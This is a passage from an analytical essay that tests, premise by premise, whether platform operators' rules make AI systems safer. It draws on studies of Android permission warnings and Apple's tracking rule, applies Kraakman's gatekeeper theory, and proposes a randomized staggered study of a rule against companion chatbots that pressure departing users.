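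The evidence on distillation comes mostly from the companies that forbid it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that its web data could contain text from other models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If these accusations are accurate, the bans failed to stop several well-funded developers. The accusations don't show how much those developers' models gained, or how much more the developers would have copied without the bans.

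Smaller developers can also distil a model whose licence allows it. DeepSeek released R1 on terms that let anyone train other models on its outputs, and published smaller models distilled from R1. A company that obeys OpenAI's ban can therefore distil a Chinese model instead. To find out how often this happens, researchers could track which models developers name as the source of their training data before and after OpenAI or Anthropic tightens its terms. They would miss developers who conceal a forbidden source, so a rise in declared use of R1 might partly reflect more developers hiding their use of GPT and Claude.

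## The argument that platform rules make AI safer, premise by premise

A rule that an operator adopts for commercial reasons can still make AI systems safer, and a sincere safety rule can fail to. In both cases, the argument that platform rules improve safety rests on five premises:

1. Developers depend on the platform, so losing access would hurt them.
2. The operator can detect violations.
3. The operator will act on what it detects, even at a cost to itself.
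4. Developers can't cheaply move to a platform with looser rules.
5. The changes that developers make leave the public with safer systems.

Dependence and switching are separate premises because a developer may need a platform today and still be able to replace it within a month.

Lawyers have asked a similar question about accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people who could have prevented someone else's misconduct. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for such penalties. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter with ordinary penalties. Gatekeepers must not already have enough reason of their own to stop it. They must be able and willing to stop it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives the wrongdoers have. Legal rules must be able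 to make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The last two conditions largely overlap with the premises about detection, action and switching. The second condition fits poorly with the argument for voluntary platform rules, because Kraakman was looking for cases where gatekeepers' own incentives are too weak, while that argument assumes they are strong enough.

Kevin Boudreau and Andrei Hagiu's *Platform Rules* (2009) gives a reason to expect some voluntary effort from platform owners. It describes them as private regulators that can set conditions because they can exclude people. They regulate through contracts, technology and information as well as prices. An owner that stops developers from cheating customers makes its platform more attractive. But it regulates for profit, so it has less reason to protect people who aren't its customers, such as a woman whose photograph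 a stranger uploads to a nudify app.

Researchers have tested few AI rules against a comparison group. Some of the best evidence comes from mobile phones, where Google and Apple changed their rules for huge numbers of developers at once.

### Dependence on the platform

In August 2017 Google began warning some Android developers that their apps asked for unusual permissions, such as access to the camera or the user's contacts. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019) describe the system, which they helped to build at Google, in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*. For each app, software picked the 150 to 200 most similar apps, using their descriptions and data on which apps people looked at together. If fewer than 1% of those apps asked for the same permission (3% from September 2018), Google privately warned the developer. Developers could ignore the warning, but in it Google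 mentioned that unnecessary permissions could make an app less visible in its store.

Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with two other groups.

| Group | Number of apps | Removed at least one permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Asked for unusual permissions but got no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| Asked for nothing unusual | More than 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

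The second group is the fairest comparison. If it shows what the warned developers would have done without a warning, the warnings changed the behaviour of about 14% of the warned apps, or roughly 2,600. This is far fewer than the 11,289 apps that removed something, but still a lot for a message that carried no penalty.

However, Google didn't choose the groups at random. The unwarned developers were those who didn't receive Google's report on pre-release tests of their apps. Developers who received it may have been more careful or updated their apps more often, so the warnings may not have caused all of the 14%. Developers also removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had questioned. The share ranged from 7% for the camera to 65% for the list of accounts on the phone.

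AI providers could copy this method for anything developers have to declare. If Wrenfield's chatbot requested access to subscribers' email and hardly any other companion chatbot did, software could detect this without determining the reason for the request. The method wouldn't work for what the chatbot says, because no developer can list that in advance.

A more basic objection to the dependence premise is that the people most determined to cause harm may depend on a platform the least. Wrenfield has staff, subscribers and a reputation to protect, while a scammer can abandon an account and open another. Some AI companies do not need permission at all, such as those whose crawlers ignore robots.txt. But ordinary companies also cause harm through carelessness, as the maker of the Kumma teddy bear apparently did, and a platform has real influence over them. The premise is therefore much more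 likely to hold for rules against careless design than for rules against deliberate crime.

### Detecting violations

Apple's tracking rule shows how much detecting a violation depends on where it occurs. Since April 2021, the App Tracking Transparency (ATT) policy has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple could therefore enforce this part of the rule without having to catch violators. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* notes that the rule and its enforcement began together, whereas authorities often enforce privacy laws much later, if at all.

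*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before the change and one from October 2021. The researchers examined each app's code, then ran it for 30 seconds and recorded what it sent over the internet. The figures below cover the 1,685 apps they could install and test.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
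| Apps that sent out the advertising identifier | 26% | 0% |
| Tracking libraries (ready-made tracking code) per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tracking domains contacted per app at first launch | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent out the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The fall to zero is weaker evidence about developers than it looks. In the second round of tests, the researchers set the phone to refuse all tracking, so it gave every app a row of zeros instead of the identifier. The result shows that Apple's block worked, regardless of what developers wanted. Developers do choose which tracking libraries to include, and the number of those hardly changed.

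Nine apps got round the block by sending details about the phone to Umeng, an Alibaba-owned company, whose servers worked out an identifier that different apps could share. Apple forbids this practice, known as fingerprinting. Kollnig and colleagues reported it to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching an identifier from Umeng, and others had added a layer of encryption that hid what they were sending.

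The study has no comparison group, so the increases in the table could be part of a wider trend. Google, for example, had merged some of its services, which changed the domains that apps contacted. The sample also includes only older free apps that their developers were still updating.

The same division applies to AI. A model provider can block a reply on its own computers, just as Apple can withhold an identifier. It has much more trouble controlling what happens on Wrenfield's server, such as sending the riskiest conversations to a different company's model. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away for simple reasons, and chaperones, who watch clients through a long relationship. A provider acts as a bouncer when it checks a customer's identity and more like a chaperone when it monitors the customer's requests for months, though it sees only part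 of what the customer does.

Rules that rely on developers' own statements are weaker still. Apple also requires developers to label their apps with the data they collect. Kollnig and colleagues found that 22.2% of the apps they studied were labeled as collecting no data, yet 80.2% of those contained at least one tracking library. Some of the libraries may have been inactive, but 68.6% of these apps contacted a tracking domain as soon as they were opened.

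An operator doesn't need to catch everyone, though, because developers may obey if the risk is high enough. Kesler (2025) compared what 852 apps disclosed about sharing device identifiers with what they actually did. About 40% didn't comply, and those apps earned at least 10% more from advertising than they would have by complying. If an app makes $100,000 a year by complying and $110,000 by cheating, and its developer loses the whole year's income when caught, cheating is more profitable on average unless the operator catches more than one violator in 11. That rate is easy to reach for violations that software can recognise, but may be harder for those that show up only in long private conversations.

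### Acting at a cost

Some AI companies have upheld their rules at considerable expense. Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use, and the US government responded by telling its agencies to stop using the company's products.

Apple's tracking rule is poor evidence of such willingness, because Apple may have profited from it. Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe* points out that Apple generally gets no share of publishers' advertising revenue but earns commission on some purchases and subscriptions. A rule that makes advertising less profitable therefore costs Apple little, and could push developers towards payments on which Apple earns commission. Apple also doesn't count it as tracking when a company uses only data from its own products, which exempts much of what Apple does itself.

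Competition authorities objected to how Apple applied the rule. France fined the company €150 million in March 2025 and Italy fined it about €98.6 million that December, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads*. In August 2026 Germany's authority announced that Apple was changing the rule after a case there. These cases don't show that the rule was bad for privacy, but they do mean that we can't infer how Apple would treat an expensive rule from its enthusiasm for a profitable one.

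AI companies and app stores often have rules that cost them money to enforce. Anthropic earns part of its revenue from customers who break its rules, and app stores take a share of what nudify apps earn. Operators have other reasons to enforce their rules, such as bad publicity and pressure from payment companies, but these tend to arise after a scandal.

If operators' own incentives are too weak, Kraakman's answer is to make them legally responsible. This could make the premise true, but a badly designed law can make operators less vigilant. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, in part because it believed the company could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy did screen messages. Until Congress overrode the second ruling in 1996, a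 company could therefore reduce its legal risk by screening less. A law that punished AI providers only for violations they knew about would also tempt them to look less closely. One that punished them for every violation might lead them to drop any customer who looked slightly risky.

### Moving to another platform

Apple's rule was a hard test of whether developers would leave, because it reduced many developers' income. App developers told Britain's competition authority that they had lost around 25% to 30% or more of their revenue, according to PPC Land. These are the developers' own figures, and they had a reason to complain. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured the rule's effect on online shops that advertised through Meta. Shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative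 to less dependent ones, and small shops bore most of the loss.

Few app developers left, however. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's store with Google's, which had no such rule, over 18 months around the change:

effect = (change in Apple's store) − (change in Google's store)

By this measure, about 16% fewer new apps than expected arrived in Apple's store and about 7% more left. Most of the shortfall came in the first few weeks, and arrivals then recovered. Developers also cut their use of advertising code by about 9%. Cheyre and colleagues regard most of these effects as economically trivial, but the drop in new apps exceeds their threshold for triviality. They couldn't observe developers' profits.

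The comparison between the two stores may exaggerate the harm to apps in Apple's store, a weakness that also matters for AI. Kollnig and colleagues mention reports that advertisers had moved money from iPhones to Android phones. If the reports are right, the rule helped apps in Google's store, which widened the gap between the two.

Developers who stayed put more effort into their products in at least one respect. Nowak, Janssen and Figge (2025) used a language model to sort apps' update notes and found that new features became less common after a platform announced a stricter privacy policy. The decline was smaller among the apps that the policy affected, and new features may even have become more common in them. They suggest that developers who relied on targeted advertising were trying to make up for its lower value.

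This loyalty probably has more to do with iPhones than with rules. Developers have mostly had to use Apple's store to reach iPhone owners, so leaving means losing those customers. Wrenfield, by contrast, can change its model provider without its subscribers noticing, except perhaps in the character's style. The Apple evidence therefore applies fairly well to app stores that review AI products, but poorly to model providers.

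Downloadable models weaken the premise further, and Zittrain describes a similar change in file sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-swapping software, but he argues that the ruling had no practical impact on how people used such software. The newest programs needed no central service, so there was no company to shut down. Downloaded models don't depend on a central service either, as the return of Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face showed.

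Competitors may also help developers get round a rule. HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules* summarises research by Madhulika Kaul, who found that competing platforms weaken compliance by encouraging circumvention. An operator also has to catch more violators when developers can switch platforms. If the developer in the earlier example could earn $50,000 on another platform after losing access, the operator would have to catch more than one violator in six, instead of one in 11, to make cheating unprofitable.

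Some developers can avoid a new rule without leaving the platform. Android 6.0 made apps ask for sensitive permissions one at a time during use, instead of all at once before installation. But Google let developers put off the upgrade for up to three years. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied the choice this gave developers between the latest features and easier access to users' data. An AI provider that keeps an old model available on its old terms offers developers the same choice.

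The best defence of the switching premise is that the most capable models have few substitutes. The premise can therefore hold for misuse that requires those models, even though it fails for ordinary misuse. It will need checking again whenever a better downloadable model comes out.

### From changed behaviour to safer systems

Android permissions are a favourable case for the last premise. An app without permission to read someone's contacts can't read them, so a developer who removes the permission reduces the risk. But some of the permissions had become obsolete in newer versions of Android, so removing those would have protected few people.

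Apple's rule had a less certain effect on privacy. According to PPC Land, Reinhold Kesler followed about 584,000 apps in Apple's store in 2021. The rule raised the share that charged for downloads by only 0.071 percentage points, so developers didn't replace advertising with paid apps. But among apps that survived until 2025, the share that reported collecting data linked to users' identities rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Apps that arrived after the rule were more likely to collect names and email addresses, which companies can use to recognise people without Apple's identifier.

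Part of this increase may reflect better disclosure, because many apps had no privacy label in 2021 and most had one by 2025. Other causes may also have contributed, since the data collection figures include no comparison with Google's store. But if even a third of the rise was a response to Apple's rule, developers replaced some of the tracking that Apple blocked with tracking that it allowed.

AI developers could respond in the same way, by changing whatever is easiest to check. Suppose a provider requires companion chatbots to remind people that they are talking to a machine. Wrenfield can add the reminder in an afternoon, and an auditor who looks for it would record full compliance, even if Wrenfield's character is still just as likely to make lonely subscribers feel guilty for going to bed.

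Sometimes, as with many custom GPTs, the main source of the problem is the underlying model, and changing the developer's behaviour achieves little.

The premise may still be partly true. Blocking the identifier made tracking harder for small data brokers, which had few other ways to recognise people, although large companies still had plenty. Such a partial restriction is an improvement if the new behaviour does less harm than the old.

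### Calculating the net effect

The earlier calculation of displacement took the number of removals as given. Adding r, the share of violating products that the operator removes, brings in the premises about detection and action. If d is again the share of removed products that return elsewhere, and each is as harmful as before, then:

fall in the total = r × (1 − d)

Suppose an operator detects 75% of violating products and acts on 80% of those, so it removes 60%. If 40% of the removed products return elsewhere, the total falls by 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. These figures are invented, but they show how much smaller the overall effect can be than the success rate of each step.

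The next table shows what would happen if the operator could improve one of the two numbers by ten percentage points.

| Situation | Removed | Return elsewhere | Fall in the total | If the operator removes 70% | If ten points fewer return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 60% | 40% | 36% | 42% | 42% |
| Open models are a close substitute | 60% | 90% | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| Open models are a poor substitute | 60% | 10% | 54% | 63% | 60% |

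When open models are a close substitute, the share that returns matters most, and better detection achieves very little because nearly everything the operator finds comes back. An operator that wanted to reduce harm would do better to work with hosting sites and rival providers so that banned products had fewer places to go. When open models are a poor substitute, removals matter more, and the operator should spend its money on detection. In general, reducing returns helps more than improving detection whenever r and d add up to more than 100%.

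If returning products are also 1.5 times as harmful, total harm falls by 24% instead of 36% in the middle case, and rises by 21% with a close substitute. A rule of this kind increases total harm whenever d multiplied by the relative harm is greater than one.

Like a count of removals, the formula leaves out developers whom the rule deters. It also leaves out developers who fix their products after a warning, as many of Google's did, and the burden on innocent people, which Kraakman wanted to count.

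### A study that could settle the question

To measure all of this for AI, a provider could introduce a rule for different developers at different times. Suppose it decides to ban companion chatbots from pressuring people who try to end a conversation. It first groups accounts that have the same owner, then randomly assigns each group one of four starting dates, three months apart.

Independent testers talk to every chatbot each month through ordinary customer accounts, starting three months before the rule first takes effect. They follow a script, say goodbye, and record what the chatbot does, without knowing whether it is under the rule yet. The rule's effect is the change among chatbots already under it minus the change among those still waiting. Because a lottery decides who waits, this avoids the main weakness of Google's comparison.

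The study would need a manageable number of chatbots. If 20% of chatbots pressure people without the rule and 12% do with it, about 330 in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The testers must also follow developers who leave. They could use fingerprinting questions to find out which model is answering, and search app stores and hosting sites for the same characters under new names. A panel of volunteers who share which chatbots they use would show where the customers went. The provider would supply its records of warnings and suspensions, which separate the rule's existence from its enforcement. The results could then distinguish between explanations that a count of removals can't:

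| Violations on the provider's platform | Violations across all platforms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall by a similar amount | The rule works as its supporters claim |
| Fall | Barely fall | Developers or users moved elsewhere |
| Barely fall | Barely fall | The provider missed violations or didn't act, or developers didn't care |

Users could bias the comparison by moving from chatbots under the rule to chatbots not yet under it, much as advertisers may have moved from iPhones to Android. The rule would then make the second group look worse, and the study would exaggerate the rule's benefit. To avoid this, the provider could set starting dates by country or language instead of by developer, since few people would switch to a chatbot in a language they don't speak. This would leave fewer groups to compare, so the estimate would be less precise.

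The study would also work only if developers got short notice and couldn't postpone the change. If they could stay on an old model under the old terms, those with the most to lose would probably do so, and the study would mostly measure developers with less to lose.

Delaying protection for some people is hard to justify ethically when the rule bars help with weapons, but easier when the rule is milder and the provider would have introduced it gradually anyway. Some rules already take effect in stages. OpenAI's approval rule for routers and gateways leaves existing agreements in place, so it may apply to companies at different times as their contracts expire. If the expiry dates are unrelated to how well a company is run, researchers could use them instead of a lottery, though they would still need OpenAI's records.

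The same design would work poorly for rare disasters. If one product in 1,000 helped someone do serious damage and a rule halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 products in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop. They would instead have to measure an earlier step, such as how often trained testers can get dangerous help from any platform or downloadable model before and after the rule.
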